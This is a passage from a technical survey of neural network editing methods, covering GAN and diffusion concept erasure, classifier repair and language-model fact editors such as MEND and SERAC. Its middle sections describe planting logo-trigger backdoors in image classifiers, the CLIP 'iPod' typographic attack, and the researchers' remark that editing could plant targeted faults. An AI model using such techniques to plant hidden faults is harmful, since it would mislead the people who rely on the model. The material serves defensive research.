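Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens, each with and without windows, and marked the places away from the windows where the reflected light differed. They then searched for a weight change that swapped the reflections, so that tabletops were dim with windows and bright without them. Because there was no single key to insert, they let the search find the direction instead of computing it from C, reducing the change to rank one every ten steps. They repeated the search for each layer, and layer 6 fitted best.

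In the edited generator, adding a window makes the reflections fainter. Changing a single direction in one layer was apparently enough to reverse the relationship between windows and reflections. That direction may not contain the whole relationship, since other layers must still draw the window, the table and the light. The evidence is weaker than for the other edits because it consists of example pictures without a success rate.

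### Closed-form edits in text-to-image models

The rank-one update became the basis for editing facts in GPT models, and it is still in use. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies it to image classifiers. Image generation, however, has largely moved from GANs to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually following a text prompt.

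In these models, the text influences the image through cross-attention layers, where two matrices transform each word's vector c. In attention, the outputs of one matrix are called "keys" and those of the other "values". The memory view uses these terms differently, with c as the key and either matrix's output as the value.

Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, edited Stable Diffusion using a pair of prompts such as "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". Their method, TIME, changes both matrices so that "roses" in the first prompt returns what it used to return in the second. It needs no images, and a formula gives the new weights directly in about 0.4 seconds. To protect other prompts, TIME penalises changes to the matrices equally in every direction. For a single word, this amounts to the calculation above that ignores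 C.

On 104 test edits, the edited model's images matched the new assumption 88.10% of the time for the original prompt and 69.04% for related ones. Accuracy on neighbouring prompts that should have stayed the same fell from 90.13% to 68.34%. For example, an edit that makes dogs green should not change cats. Standard measures of overall picture quality barely changed, so they would not have shown this drop.

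*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (UCE), by Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, including David Bau (2023), brought back the key statistics in a different form. The user lists concepts to preserve, and the word vectors for those concepts replace K, so the edit avoids the directions of those vectors. To erase an artist's style, UCE makes the artist's name return the same values as the word "art". It could erase 100 artists at once with little loss of picture quality, but erasing 500 raised the Fréchet Inception Distance from about 15 to 72.40. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a later closed-form method, EMCID, can make more than 1,000 edits at once.

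UCE also looked very precise on ordinary objects. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten classes one at a time, without listing any concepts to preserve. On average, a classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other nine stayed about the same. But the classes, which included a church, a French horn and a kind of fish, had little in common, so the result may not hold for similar objects.

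Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) used a harder test in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, with 5,056 prompts, many for closely related things such as a red car and a red bus. After UCE edits, the erased concept still appeared in about 30% of cases. Accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from about 92% to 67%, which was still the best preservation among the six methods tested. Concepts closest to the erased one were damaged most, yet erasing a broad category such as "vehicle" often left its members, such as cars, intact. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) add that some methods, including UCE, mostly steer the model away from a concept without removing it.

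The damage to neighbours follows partly from the mathematics. Listing a concept for preservation penalises shifts in its output but doesn't forbid them. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that if a preserved concept overlaps with the edited one, after weighting by the key statistics, the preserved concept's output must shift by at least a corresponding fraction of the edit. The two-dimensional example follows the same pattern, with shifts of 0.2 and 0.8 times the requested change.

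Zhang and colleagues prevent any change to the preserved concepts by replacing C⁻¹k\* with the part of k\* that is perpendicular to all of them. In the example, preserving (1, 0) gives the row vector (0, 1) and the new matrix [[1, 0], [0, 3]]. The protected key's output then stays the same, but the other key's output shifts by 2, more than under either of the earlier calculations. Preserving both keys would leave no direction in which to make the edit. In tests on Stable Diffusion and the newer model FLUX, they report that their method erases concepts about as well as competing methods or better, and preserves other concepts more faithfully.

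The trade-off persists in newer models. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 3.5. The erased object was missing from 84.45% of the pictures generated from prompts for it, but recognition of other objects fell from 94.3% in the unedited model to 82.23%. When they removed up to ten concepts one after another, the combined score for removal and preservation dropped sharply, which they attribute to errors that build up over repeated weight changes. Kumar and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Gandikota and colleagues had already found that UCE has a limit even when it makes all its edits at once.

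## Teaching an image classifier to treat snow as road and to ignore pasted text

A classifier produces only a label, so a user can't paste a hat into its output to show what the network should do differently. To use the rank-one update on classifiers, Santurkar and colleagues instead took the key and the value from a pair of input images that differ in one respect.

### From a pair of images to an edit

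In the earlier example of a car given wooden wheels, x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one. A mask marks the pixels that the wheels cover, and shrinking it to the chosen layer's resolution gives the matching positions in that layer.

The method runs both pictures through the network. The keys k\* are the vectors that enter the layer at the marked positions when the input is x′, with the wooden wheels. The values v\* are the vectors that leave the layer at the same positions when the input is x, with the ordinary wheels. The method then searches for a rank-one update that makes the layer map k\* to v\*, as in the image generators. The edit takes a little over a minute. With several exemplars, the search covers the marked positions in all of them.

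The edit needs no label because its target is an internal state that the network already produces for an ordinary wheel. If the network also relies on wheels to recognise scooters and trucks, the edit should help it recognise those too. Fine-tuning on x′ instead raises the probability of the label "car", which can happen in many ways unrelated to wheels, such as predicting "car" more often for every picture.

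In ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, each block adds its input to its output through a skip connection, which can weaken or cancel a change made inside the block. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edit only the last layer of a ResNet block and count the skip connection as part of that layer's output.

### Vehicles on snowy roads

For a realistic test, they took a VGG16 classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and searched the photo site Flickr for photographs of vehicles and other roadside objects in heavy snow. They found about 20 each of racing cars, army tanks, fire trucks, car wheels, school buses and motor scooters, and nine of traffic lights.

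To make the synthetic exemplar, the researchers marked the road by hand in an ImageNet picture of a police van and replaced it with a snow texture. They then edited the layer to give the same output for the snowy road as it had for the bare road. Police vans were not among the test classes, so the edit could improve the results only if it generalized to other classes and from a pasted texture to real snow.

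The edit lowered the error rate in several classes. Santurkar and colleagues compared it with local fine-tuning, which trains only the edited layer, and global fine-tuning, which also trains every layer after it. Both used the same picture plus its label, and neither improved accuracy on the snow photographs. The test is so small that a single photograph shifts the error rate of most classes by about five percentage points, so the improvement across several classes is better evidence than the size of the gain in any one of them.

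An edit that makes snow look like road could reduce accuracy on classes such as "ski", where snow is a useful clue. A segmentation network detected snow in 246 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05% after the edit, which means three fewer were classified correctly. That rules out broad damage to snowy scenes, but one class could still have suffered a noticeable loss. ImageNet has only 50 test images per class, so three errors in the same class would lower its accuracy by six percentage points.

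### The word "iPod"

The other realistic case concerned CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions and can classify a photograph by choosing the class name that fits it best. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues had found that CLIP could mistake a household object for an iPod if someone attached a piece of paper labeled "iPod" to it.

Santurkar and colleagues reproduced this with a teapot, a mug, a flower pot, a roll of toilet paper, a vase and a wine bottle. They photographed each object plain, with a blank piece of paper, and with "iPod" written on the paper. CLIP classified the objects correctly with the blank paper but labeled all six as iPods when the paper had the word on it, so the word rather than the paper caused the error.

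They tried two exemplars, the photograph of the teapot with its handwritten label and an ImageNet picture of a can opener with "iPod" typed onto it. The matching original for each had a white patch in place of the text. Both edits corrected every error. The can opener is more convincing because it was not one of the six test objects and its text was typed, while the test used handwriting.

Local fine-tuning left the mug, the toilet paper and the vase labelled as iPods. Global fine-tuning corrected five of the six objects but labelled the vase a teapot, because the model now associated the word "iPod" with "teapot", the label paired with it in fine-tuning. Global fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures of iPods, while the edit left that accuracy almost unchanged.

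The test was very small, with six objects photographed against a plain background and only one word, "iPod". An attacker could write a different word, and the experiment did not show whether making CLIP ignore "iPod" would also make it ignore other words.

### A larger test with restyled images

To test many more edits, Santurkar and colleagues made altered images automatically. Segmentation networks marked concepts such as grass, roads and wheels in photographs. One network recognised 182 concepts and another 1,230. A style-transfer program then repainted each marked region in the texture of another picture, producing, for example, snowy roads or wooden wheels. The team used eight styles for the edits, including graffiti, gravel and fur, with three sample textures for each.

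To exclude combinations that wouldn't make a sensible test, they kept a concept only if it appeared in at least 20% of the test images of three or more classes, and if restyling it cut accuracy on those images by at least 15%. They also removed cases by hand where the concept was more or less the object to be classified. For example, if every dog in the data has a wooden texture, it may be impossible to tell a terrier from a poodle, and no edit could be expected to fix that.

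In each test, the exemplars came from one randomly chosen class. In one, they showed English springer spaniels on grass that the program had turned into snow, and the test images included Scotch terriers and warthogs. Only images that the classifier had got right before the restyling counted, since the edit could not be expected to correct other mistakes. The score was:

errors corrected = (N_pre − N_post) / N_pre

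Here N_pre and N_post are the numbers of restyled images the classifier got wrong before and after the edit. If an edit reduces 200 errors to 150, it scores 25%. If it fixes 50 of the 200 errors but adds 70 new ones, it scores −10%.

With only three exemplars, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. It also worked when the test images had a different texture from the exemplars, such as another kind of wood. Fine-tuning corrected errors in the class that supplied the exemplars but usually caused more errors than it fixed in the others. Adding exemplars improved editing on all classes but improved fine-tuning only on the exemplars' own class. The pattern held for VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset of scene images.

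In the generator method, Bau and colleagues matched keys to values only inside the marked region. Santurkar and colleagues got even better results by dropping the mask and matching every position in the altered image to its counterpart in the original. They attribute the improvement to the unchanged parts of the picture, which constrain the edit because the layer's output there has to stay the same. Dropping the mask also saves the user from marking a region, provided that the two images differ only in the intended way.

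They also tried letting the layer's weights change freely instead of limiting the update to rank one. The edits were then much less effective, both on the exemplars' class and on other classes, probably because the unrestricted update overfitted to a few pictures. This supports the rank-one form more directly than the generator experiments did, although removing the rank restriction also removes the protection that the key statistics give to common keys.

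Restyled images also help a user find out what to edit. When Santurkar and colleagues restyled the grass in photographs of croquet balls, VGG16's accuracy fell by 25%, but the same change did not affect its accuracy on collies. Recognising grooms depended on dresses, and recognising tench, a kind of fish, depended on people, presumably because anglers pose with their catch. An edit worth making in one classifier may be pointless in another, since changing the trees cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on three-toed sloths by more than 30% but VGG16's by less than 5%.

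### What the small number of exemplars leaves out

Santurkar and colleagues computed each edit from three exemplars but needed more images to choose its settings. For each combination of concept and style, they tried several layers and learning rates and kept the setting that worked best on 30% of the restyled images, which included classes other than the exemplars' own. They measured the results on the remaining 70%. They chose the settings for fine-tuning the same way, so the comparison is fair, but somebody with only three pictures could not repeat the selection.

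The snow and iPod tests are a better guide to what such a user could expect, because the researchers did not tune the method on those photographs. They used settings that had done well in the larger test and edited the last convolutional layer, which was a reasonable default since edits to VGG16 had generally worked better in deeper layers.

Santurkar and colleagues also rejected any setting that lowered overall test accuracy by more than 0.25%, and made no edit if every setting did. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, this cap allows 125 additional mistakes, enough to misclassify every image in two classes if the mistakes were concentrated there. However, they found that the exact cap made little difference to their results.

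The user also has to judge which concepts to edit, because the method can't. Treating snow as road makes sense for a system that has to recognise vehicles in all weathers, but the researchers warn against it when some classes can't be recognised without snow. It would be a poor edit for the scene classifier that relied on a snow unit to identify ski resorts. They add that an attacker could use the same technique to plant a fault, such as errors on photographs of one group of people.

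### Repairing backdoors and spurious features

Later researchers used the rank-one edit to remove backdoors from classifiers. A backdoor, or neural Trojan, is a fault that an attacker plants by adding a pattern to some training images and giving them a false label. The trained network behaves normally unless an image contains the pattern. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* repairs this with the same kind of image pair as before, in which the image with the pattern supplies the key and a cleaned copy supplies the value.

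Its main addition is a way of choosing the layer. When the researchers edited the layers of a ResNet-18 one at a time, the best layer varied with the fault and the dataset, so always editing the last one was not ideal. To predict the best layer for a given pair, they calculate how much each feature in a layer contributes to the difference between the network's predictions for the two images:

Mᵢ = (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂fᵢ dα

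Here x̃ is the corrupted image and x the clean one, fᵢ is feature i of the layer, and F is the network's prediction. The integral averages the feature's effect on the prediction as the corrupted image gradually changes into the clean one. In every layer, the contributions add up to the same total, F(x) − F(x̃), so layers can be compared. The method combines the contributions with the editing direction C⁻¹k\* and edits the layer with the highest score. It then measures the fault again and repeats the process until the two predictions nearly agree or overall accuracy has dropped too far.

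The researchers planted backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers by blending a Firefox logo into 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 0.1% of those in ImageNet. Attack success is the share of images with the logo that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

| Repair | Clean images used | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
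|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.67% | 99.94% | 69.05% | 87.24% |
| Fine-tuning the last convolutional layer | 1 | 90.83% | 73.07% | 65.95% | 79.91% |
| Fine-tuning the last convolutional layer | 20 | 91.58% | 13.22% | 68.42% | 21.86% |
| Rank-one edit, last layer | 1 | 92.93% | 2.57% | 67.87% | 3.01% |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 1 | 93.65% | 1.34% | 66.77% | 1.61% |
| Rank-one edit, chosen layers | 20 | 93.61% | 0.26% | 68.84% | 0.12% |

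Editing with one cleaned image worked far better than fine-tuning with 20. Most of the improvement came from the rank-one edit itself, since editing just the last layer cut attack success on ImageNet from 87.24% to 3.01%. Choosing which layers to edit reduced it further but lowered accuracy by another 1.1 percentage points. The choice of layers mattered more with a different logo, where attack success on ImageNet was 15.24% after editing the last layer and 6.15% after editing the chosen ones.

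The repair also worked for logos in other positions. In a network with logos planted in several places, an edit based on one image with the logo at the bottom right cut attack success from 99.74% to 6.36% for that position, and to between 8.95% and 9.47% for three others. This is partly expected because a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere in the image.

The researchers also give a theoretical reason why repair should be easier than adapting a classifier to new conditions such as snow. A network with a backdoor was trained on the pattern, so the pattern's key is among those that make up C. A new kind of key may have a component perpendicular to all the stored keys, and the researchers argue that this component disturbs what the layer already does. This seems mistaken, because such a component adds nothing to the stored keys' outputs and so should make the edit safer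 for them.

They also tested spurious features, which occur alongside a class in the training data but are unrelated to it. In a set of skin lesion photographs, some benign lesions appear next to coloured patches. A classifier scored 87.50% on images with patches and only 61.50% on images without them. The researchers cleaned ten images by covering the patches with skin from elsewhere in the picture, then used them to edit the classifier. It then scored 62.50% with patches and 61.00% without. Fine-tuning with 20 cleaned images gave 64.50% and 53.00%, so it weakened the shortcut but made the classifier worse at judging lesions without patches. The edit removed most of the shortcut but did not improve the classifier's poor judgement of the lesions themselves, which the high score on images with patches had hidden.

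On Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background gives a misleading clue to the kind of bird, editing with ten cleaned images raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 62.90% to 69.18% and barely changed overall accuracy. The gain is modest compared with the backdoor results, probably because a whole background is harder to isolate than a logo that always looks the same.

The method for choosing a layer picked the best one in four of five ResNet-18 networks, four of five ResNet-34s and one of two EfficientNet-B4s. These results are encouraging, but the samples are very small. For language models, researchers dispute whether locating a behaviour shows where to edit it. The user also has to know about the fault already and have an example of it, so detecting a hidden backdoor is a separate problem.

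*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) makes an even smaller change. It treats the images with a spurious feature as an imaginary subclass of the real class and removes this subclass by changing a single weight. The user can control how strongly to suppress the feature, which is useful when the feature is only partly misleading. The reported results match or exceed those of competing methods.

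### Attention heads in vision transformers

These edits to VGG and ResNet classifiers all changed convolutional layers. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. An extra token collects information from the patches through attention, and the network predicts the class from this token. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head separately combines information from the patches and adds its result to the extra token's hidden state.

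A single attention head can lower the probability of the correct label. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) describes a photograph of an overskirt that a vision transformer classified badly. Removing one head in the last layer sharply raised the probability of the correct label. In another picture, one head contributed mainly to the label "sunglass" and another to "jersey", and removing the jersey head made "sunglass" more likely. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

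Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) compared the attention and MLP layers of the transformer block more systematically in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*. They found that attention has a stronger influence on the predictions of vision transformers, whereas earlier methods had mostly followed the work on language models and edited the MLP layers. Their method first identifies the attention heads most responsible for a wrong prediction and removes the corresponding features. It then learns a matrix that adjusts the resulting image representation to keep predictions on unrelated images stable. They report better generalisation and specificity than existing methods on several datasets and editing benchmarks. This comparison with existing methods matters more than the finding about influence, because a part of the network that strongly affects predictions can still be a bad place to edit if it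 affects too many of them.

Other work suggests that heads are specialised enough to edit. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads of language models and of models that combine images and text by their relevance to a chosen concept. Editing as few as 1% of the heads was enough to suppress or strengthen the concept in the output, including in image classification.

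A rank-one edit can specify a replacement, but removing features from a head or switching off a unit cannot. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea, null-space editing, to vision transformers for medical images. It gives chosen inputs the same kind of exact protection that Zhang and colleagues used in diffusion models.

In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) train a second network to select a small set of weights for each error, rather than choosing in advance which part of the network to change. The second network learns from practice images made by pasting a piece of one picture into another. Ordinary fine-tuning then changes only the selected weights. They tested this on kinds of photographs that are rare in the training data and on AI-generated images, and report that a user can adjust the balance between generalisation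 and specificity. Fine-tuning may therefore do much less damage when the weights it can change are not chosen by guesswork.

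## Constrained fine-tuning, trained editor networks and an external store of edits

Trained editor networks were applied to language models before vision transformers. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers published five methods that could handle the earlier example, in which a model should name Boris Johnson instead of Theresa May as UK prime minister. One of these, capped fine-tuning, can start as soon as an edit is requested, while the other four must first be trained on many practice edits.

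### A cap on how far each weight can move

Zhu and colleagues introduced the cap described earlier because checking the unaltered facts at every training step would be expensive. Their method solves

minimise (1/m) Σ L(x; θ) subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ

Here θ₀ denotes the original weights and θ the edited weights. The sum runs over m training examples that state the new facts, and the loss L is small when the model gives the new answer. The most stable version limits each weight separately. After every gradient step, it moves any weight that is more than δ from its original value back to a distance of δ.

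The cap prevented most of the damage that altering 32 facts did to BERT-Base's accuracy on other facts. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned only the last of its twelve blocks without a cap, the model got 82.50% of the altered facts right but just 1.12% of the others. With the cap, it got 77.84% of the altered facts and 43.40% of the others right, compared with 50.50% of all facts before the edit. Altering 512 facts was much harder. The first block now gave the best results of the three they compared, with 72.85% of the altered facts right but only 21.06% of the others. Including unaltered facts in the training data did not improve the results for that block.

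Each altered fact also required more than one example. The researchers used T-REx, a collection with 1,282,567 training questions about 34,039 facts, or about 38 per fact, and changed the answer in every question about an altered fact. Updating who is prime minister this way would mean collecting dozens of sentences that require the name.

De Cao and colleagues object that capping the change in the weights doesn't directly control what the model says about other subjects, because a tiny change can alter many answers and a large one may alter hardly any.

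### Training a model to be easy to edit

Sinitsin and colleagues kept gradient descent as the editing method and changed the model instead. Their method, Editable Training, prepares the weights so that a few gradient steps will fix a mistake with little effect elsewhere. It minimises

L(θ) = L_base(θ) + c_edit L_edit(θ) + c_loc L_loc(θ)

The first term is the ordinary training loss. To compute the other two, the method makes a practice edit with up to ten gradient steps, which gives edited weights θ̂. The second term checks whether the edit succeeded:

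L_edit = max(0, l_e(θ̂)), where l_e(θ̂) = max_y log p(y | x, θ̂) − log p(y_ref | x, θ̂)

For the question about the prime minister, y_ref is "Boris Johnson". The difference is zero when no other answer is more probable and positive otherwise. The third term measures specificity by comparing the model's predictions before and after the edit on ordinary inputs:

L_loc = E_x KL( p(y | x, θ) ‖ p(y | x, θ̂) )

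KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. The constants c_edit and c_loc set the balance between the terms. Each gradient step is differentiable, so training can backpropagate through the whole practice edit and adjust the starting weights so that the next edit works better.

On the small CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, Editable Training cut the average shift in test error per edit from 1.77 to 0.86 percentage points, and the model was as accurate as before. Giving more weight to L_loc cut the shift to 0.65 points but raised the test error from 6.3% to 7.19%. Training took about two and a half times as long as usual.

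For ImageNet, Sinitsin and colleagues started from pretrained classifiers. Preparing existing layers of a ResNet-18 reduced the shift only from 3.89 to 3.78 points. Adding a new layer and editing only that layer reduced it to 0.57. Part of this gain came from the new layer itself, because training it only to reproduce the original model's predictions gave a shift of 2.80.

The choice of practice edits also mattered. The researchers corrected 1,000 photographs that classifiers nearly always get wrong, one at a time. A model trained with practice edits that changed labels at random shifted by 0.314 points per correction. The shift fell to 0.146 when the practice labels were plausible alternatives, chosen to match how highly classifiers usually rank the right answer for such photographs. Using 6,500 real photographs of this kind for practice was no better, at 0.167.

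Sinitsin and colleagues also edited a German–English translation model but did not try to change facts. When Mitchell and colleagues later applied a version of Editable Training to small language models, it matched or beat their own method on some tests. It needed too much memory for the largest models, because it updates the whole network and keeps a second copy to check that the predictions have not changed.

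### KnowledgeEditor predicts the weight change

De Cao and colleagues left the language model alone and trained a separate editor network, or hypernetwork, to compute the weight change. For the prime minister, their KnowledgeEditor takes the question, the old answer and the new one, and encodes them as a single vector. Small networks then use this vector to produce a change for each weight matrix W:

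ΔW = σ(η) · ( α̂ ⊙ ∇_W L + β̂ )

The gradient ∇_W L measures how each weight affects the loss for the new answer, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix α̂ rescales the gradient and β̂ adds an offset. Each has rank one, so the editor produces only a few vectors rather than a number for every weight. The factor σ(η) lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 leaves the weight matrix almost unchanged. De Cao and colleagues also tried leaving out the gradient, but that version learned far too slowly.

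The editor learns to make the new answer probable while keeping the KL divergence on other inputs below a limit. The limit starts loose, and training tightens it by a fifth whenever more than 90% of the edits succeed. Training can also include paraphrases of each question, though an actual edit needs only the original wording.

The main test used BART-base, a language model with 139 million weights, trained to answer questions from the zsRE collection. The last column of the table shows how often the model's other predictions stayed the same, whether those predictions were right or wrong.

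| Method | New answer to the exemplar | New answer to human-written paraphrases | Other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.68% | 93.59% | 91.43% |
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0% | 98.84% | 67.55% |
| Capped fine-tuning, all layers | 80.65% | 79.38% | 95.56% |
| KnowledgeEditor with a limit on the weights instead | 99.10% | 99.24% | 46.66% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.65% | 92.06% | 98.73% |
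| KnowledgeEditor trained with paraphrases | 94.12% | 94.53% | 98.56% |
| The same, repeating the edit if it fails | 99.55% | 97.10% | 97.68% |

The fourth row supports the objection to capping weight changes. The editor in that row had the same design, but its training limited the size of the weight change instead of the change in outputs, and each edit altered more than half of the other predictions.

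Fine-tuning only the first layer did quite well here, but it generalised badly on a second task, in which BERT judged whether claims were true. It kept 99.44% of the other predictions but changed the verdict on only 42.24% of paraphrases. KnowledgeEditor trained with paraphrases kept 98.55% of the other predictions and changed the verdict on 95.25% of paraphrases.

The question-answering edits were fairly easy in one respect, because De Cao and colleagues took each new answer from the model's own list of likely answers, excluding the top one. This resembles the prime minister request if the model already ranks Boris Johnson second. The test does not show what would happen if the new answer were a politician whose name was absent from the training text.

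### MEND and the two vectors in a gradient

MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues published later in 2021, is also an editor network, but its input is the gradient instead of the text of the request. This seems impractical for a large matrix. A matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has 100 million weights, and its gradient has as many entries. Even a linear map from that gradient to a rank-one update would need two trillion weights.

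The gradient contains far less information than its size suggests, however. Suppose the matrix W receives the vector u for one token and returns z = Wu. The loss depends on W only through z, so let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The weight W_ij affects only the i-th entry of z, and changing it by a small amount changes that entry by u_j times as much. The chain rule then gives

∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i u_j, or in matrix form ∇_W L = δuᵀ

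So for a single token, the gradient is the product of a column vector and a row vector. In the example, the two vectors together contain 20,000 numbers, while the full gradient contains 100 million. With several tokens, the gradient is the sum of these products, one per token.

MEND passes each pair (u, δ) through a small network with one hidden layer, which returns a new pair (ũ, δ̃). The edited matrix is

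W̃ = W − α Σ δ̃ũᵀ

where the sum runs over the tokens and α is a learned step size. Matrices of the same shape share one editor, with a few extra numbers for each layer, which keeps the total small. At the start of training, the editor returns its input unchanged, so it begins with the ordinary fine-tuning gradient and learns to improve on it. This start matters a great deal. In one test with a small GPT model, success fell from 86% to 27% when the editor started from random values instead.

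The transformation resembles the rank-one edit of an image generator. For another input k, each term of the update shifts the output by −α δ̃(ũᵀk). The vector ũ therefore determines which inputs the edit affects, as C⁻¹k\* did for the horses, and δ̃ determines the direction of the change. Bau and colleagues calculated the row vector from key statistics, whereas MEND learns from practice edits how to produce a suitable row vector.

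Each practice edit comes with a second wording x′, its answer y′, and an unrelated input x_loc. After applying the edit, training adjusts the editor to reduce

L = −0.1 log p_edited(y′ | x′) + KL( p_original(· | x_loc) ‖ p_edited(· | x_loc) )

In the prime minister example, x′ could be "Who is the UK PM?" and x_loc could be the question about Messi's team. The language model's weights stay fixed between edits, which saves a lot of memory compared with Editable Training. Training an editor takes less than a day on one graphics card, even for a model with more than ten billion weights.

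The main experiment compared editors on four large models. Success is the average accuracy on the exemplar and on related inputs that should give the same answer.

| Model | Weights | Fine-tuning | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 55% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 80% | 1% | 88% |
| T5-XL | 2.8 billion | 58% | 3% | 88% |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 87% | 4% | 89% |

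MEND was the most successful method on every model, though it beat fine-tuning by only two points on the largest. For the T5 models, which answered zsRE questions, no method reduced accuracy on other questions by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

The GPT results are less informative about facts, because those edits made the model continue a Wikipedia passage with ten chosen tokens. The related input was the same passage with part of its beginning removed. On GPT-J, MEND raised perplexity on other text by 0.031, compared with 0.125 for fine-tuning.

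MEND changed only MLP layers. When Mitchell and colleagues edited attention layers instead, success on T5-XL fell from 88% to 63%. KnowledgeEditor, which could change either kind of layer, had mostly changed the attention matrices that determine which tokens a layer draws information from. Trained editors can succeed by changing different weights, so the weights an editor changes don't establish where a fact is stored.

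The prime minister edit worked on T5-small, the smallest T5 model. Before the edit, the model answered "Theresa May" to both "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and "Who is the UK PM?". Afterward it answered "Boris Johnson" to both. But when another edit changed its answer for the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador, the model also named him as vice president. After a larger T5 model was edited to name Opel as the maker of the Astra, it also named Opel as the maker of the Ford F-150 and the Volkswagen Golf, though not the Ford Mustang.

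Mitchell and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the unrelated inputs used in training, which were random and so gave the editor little practice in telling one car from another. The related inputs were limited to rewordings and did not test what follows from the new fact.

MEND can make several edits at once by calculating each one separately and adding the weight changes together. In the paper's results table, its success rate on BART-base fell from 98% for one edit to 89% for 25 (96% in the text) and 67% for 125. Editable Training's success rate fell much faster, from 99% to 35% and 11%.

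### SERAC leaves the weights alone

In 2022 Mitchell and colleagues argued that the gradient may be a poor guide to an edit's scope because it reflects only how the model handles the edit example. Their next method, SERAC, uses the external list of edits described earlier.

For the prime minister, the store would contain "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When someone asks "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", a scope classifier g estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each stored edit. It picks the edit z\* with the highest probability. The system's answer is then

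h(z\*, x) if g(z\*, x) ≥ 0.5, and f(x) otherwise

where x is the question, f is the original model and h is a second, usually smaller model. The second model receives both the edit and the question, and should answer "the UK". The two parts train separately. The classifier learns from pairs of edits and inputs with a label for whether they are related, and the second model learns to answer questions given the right edit.

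Zhu and colleagues had earlier tried editing a store that was part of the model. They changed 32 entries in the built-in table of facts in FaE, a version of BERT, but the model gave the new answer only 46.88% of the time because its weights still encoded the old facts. SERAC avoids this conflict by not using the original model when it finds a relevant edit.

The main comparison applied ten edits at once to T5-large (770 million weights). The harder test added true-or-false questions and questions that follow from the edit. It also drew its unrelated questions from those most similar to the edit.

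| Method | Success, ordinary test | Other answers changed | Success, harder test | Other answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.2% | 5.4% | 32.1% | 10.9% |
| Lookup by similar internal state | 94.4% | 5.1% | 51.5% | 13.2% |
| Editable Training | 78.6% | 35.4% | 50.9% | 45.3% |
| MEND | 82.3% | 18.7% | 47.8% | 25.5% |
| Stored edit added to the prompt | 48.7% | 3.0% | 27.8% | 2.7% |
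| SERAC | 98.6% | 0.9% | 91.3% | 2.8% |

The lookup baseline returns a stored answer whenever the model's internal state is close enough to its state for an earlier exemplar. It needs no training, yet it beat MEND on both tests. So the ordinary test, which MEND's earlier evaluation also used, mostly measures whether a method can recognise a reworded question.

MEND also looks much less specific here than in its own paper, where even 125 edits lowered BART-base's accuracy by only about 1.2 percentage points. The two papers used different models and measured specificity differently. The later paper counts every changed answer, right or wrong, as De Cao and colleagues had recommended.

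The baseline that puts the stored edit in the prompt uses SERAC's classifier, but T5-large generates the answer. The baseline's low score shows that T5-large often failed to use the correction. Newer language models follow prompts more reliably, so the gap between this baseline and SERAC would probably be smaller today.

SERAC can also take instructions other than question-answer pairs. Given "Topic: vaccines Sentiment: positive", a small chatbot that had called vaccines bad described them as good. On a set of such requests, SERAC scored 99.1% and the other methods about 50%.

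Most of SERAC's mistakes came from the classifier. On the harder questions within an edit's scope, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, while the second model was right 98.7% when given the correct edit. In a fact-checking test, the classifier rejected only 70.6% of the closely related claims that it should have left to the original model. Small differences in numbers may be one cause, as when one sentence reports 105,000 deaths and another reports 111,000.

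SERAC's store takes about three kilobytes per edit. For T5-large, the extra networks raised memory use from 2.96 to 3.47 gigabytes. Questions within an edit's scope ran faster than before because the much smaller T5-small answered them. Relying on the smaller model is also a weakness, since it has to supply any other knowledge the question requires. SERAC also retrieves only one edit at a time, so it has no obvious way to answer a question that depends on two.

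### The practice edits behind one example

A user of KnowledgeEditor, MEND or SERAC supplies only one example per edit, but the system must be trained first. MEND's training set for GPT models contained about 68,000 edits, and its sets for question answering and fact-checking were of similar size. For SERAC's fact-checking test, Mitchell and colleagues adapted more than 400,000 claims paired with evidence. To change a chatbot's opinions, they generated positive and negative remarks on 15,989 topics.

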